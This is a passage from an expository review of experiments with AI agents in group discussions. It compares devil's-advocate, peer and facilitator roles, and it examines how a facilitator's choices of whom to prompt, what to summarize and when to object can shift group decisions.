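A devil's advocate combines parts of both roles. It argues about the substance, as an AI member does, but it argues against whatever the group currently favours. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues with three seniors and one junior, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. Because the seniors were in the majority, the AI mostly challenged their view.

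Juniors were happier with the process and the outcome when the AI played devil's advocate, but they did not feel significantly safer or more influential, and they wrote no more messages. A devil's advocate can therefore make people more satisfied without giving them more say. Across the whole experiment, about 80 percent of final decisions matched the seniors' preference. Neither task had a correct answer, so this doesn't show that the groups decided badly.

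The seniors seem to have got used to the objections. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report, quotes a senior who found the AI useful at first but was more inclined to ignore it "the further it went on". The report apparently covers the same groups that had only the AI's own counterarguments. It is reasonable to pay less attention to an adviser that objects on schedule. If the AI would have objected to any choice, its objection is no evidence that this choice is wrong, although its argument may still be good.

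The facilitator in the hiring task objected only when agreement seemed premature, rather than on a fixed schedule. But it could not check whether the group had agreed on the right candidate, so it would also have challenged correct decisions. More than half of the participants with a private facilitator and three quarters of those with a shared one saw at least one such objection. Nearly everyone also saw summaries, so the experiment can't show whether the objections helped.

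### Member and facilitator compared

Few experiments have compared the two roles directly. In *Towards Understanding The Impact of Generative AI Agent Roles In Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Mukhopadhyay, Luther and colleagues, 2026), six teams of four worked on digital escape-room puzzles once without AI, once with an AI peer called Ava and once with an AI facilitator called Fiona. Ava suggested ideas every three minutes and answered questions. Fiona summarized the discussion every three minutes, gave time reminders and proposed ways to divide the work.

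Teams largely ignored Fiona, whose summaries repeated what they had just said. Ava had more influence. One participant credited its hints with most of the puzzles the team solved, while others said they had relied on it too much or found its suggestions distracting. Some also talked less to their teammates, and one described Ava as a "fifth person that you interact with kind of alone".

These are preliminary findings from interviews with 24 employees of one company, so they can't establish which role produces better results. They do suggest a trade-off, because a facilitator that only repeats what the team already knows has little influence but also little to offer. Summaries may be more useful in a typed discussion with many separate facts than among people talking in the same room.

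An AI can also help before the discussion and then stay out of it. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 people in 391 groups. Discussions were better when members had first thought the issue through with a chatbot instructed to structure their reflection without directing it. The improvement was 0.31 standard deviations over no reflection and 0.27 over reflection without AI, and it was largest in groups that disagreed.

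The researchers measured the quality of the discussion, not whether groups reached better decisions. This arrangement keeps the AI's messages out of the meeting, but its questions could still shape the ideas everyone brings.

### Is a facilitator neutral?

A facilitator has to choose whom to prompt, what to summarize and when to object, and each choice can affect the decision. The hiring task shows how much can depend on whom the facilitator prompts. The table gives the number of exceptional ratings a group would know about if it had the public information and heard from only some of its members.

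| Private ratings the group has heard | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C | In the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | C |
| First member's | 3 | 1 | 2 | A |
| Second member's | 1 | 3 | 2 | B |
| Third member's | 2 | 1 | 3 | C |
| Everyone's | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |

If the facilitator prompts one member and the group then decides, its choice of member determines which candidate is ahead. A facilitator that doesn't know the ratings can't use this to favour a candidate, so its influence has no consistent direction across groups. But it can still strongly influence any one group, like the coin flips that decided the analysts' choices. The influence disappears only if the facilitator keeps prompting members until everyone has shared everything.

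Córdova and colleagues gave the shared facilitator an advantage by listing in its instructions which member held ratings on which criteria, such as mentorship and teaching for the first member. The list left out the ratings themselves, but it let the facilitator tell whose information was missing. Nobody has such a list in most meetings.

The facilitator's summaries repeated what people had said and, following a template, also counted the exceptional ratings for each candidate. The candidate with the most was the right answer, so the facilitator did the counting that decided the task. If it counted before everyone had shared their ratings, its tally could show the wrong candidate in the lead.

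Summaries can also leave some views out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI is changing life, and had several language models summarize them. Every model was worse at representing the views of people who considered themselves a minority. Some of this is unavoidable, because a short summary of 1,000 opinions has little room for rare ones. A summary of what three or four colleagues said has more room, but leaving out one person's view removes a much larger share of the discussion.

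A facilitator can influence a group as much by repeating a view as by omitting it. In the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, the facilitators seem to have shifted donations by restating people's proposals. The facilitator that mostly summarized wrote 59 percent of all the words.

Hiding the ratings from the facilitator rules out the possibility that hiring decisions improved because the AI knew the answer from the start and passed it on. It also keeps the AI from steering the group towards a conclusion it had already reached. But this protection weakens during the discussion, because the facilitator reads every rating that members mention. Its devil's advocate instructions also told it to pick a rival candidate and give "strong reasons" for that choice, so it was then arguing for an answer, even if it would have argued for a different one in another group.

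It is hard to find an AI facilitator with no knowledge of the subject, except in experiments that use invented candidates and cities. A model that facilitates the records meeting will have been trained on accounts of many similar projects. If it estimates that the move will take 13 weeks, it may be more likely to ask "Has anyone allowed for testing?" than "Could any of this go faster?" Both are normal questions for a facilitator, but the first tends to raise people's estimates and the second to lower them.

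Researchers could measure a facilitator's influence as they would a member's, by randomly varying what it does. They could randomize which member it prompts first, or which of two proposals it restates, and compare the groups' decisions. None of these experiments did so. Researchers would also need to track which way the facilitator pushed each group, because opposite pushes would cancel out in the average, as may have happened in the charity experiment.
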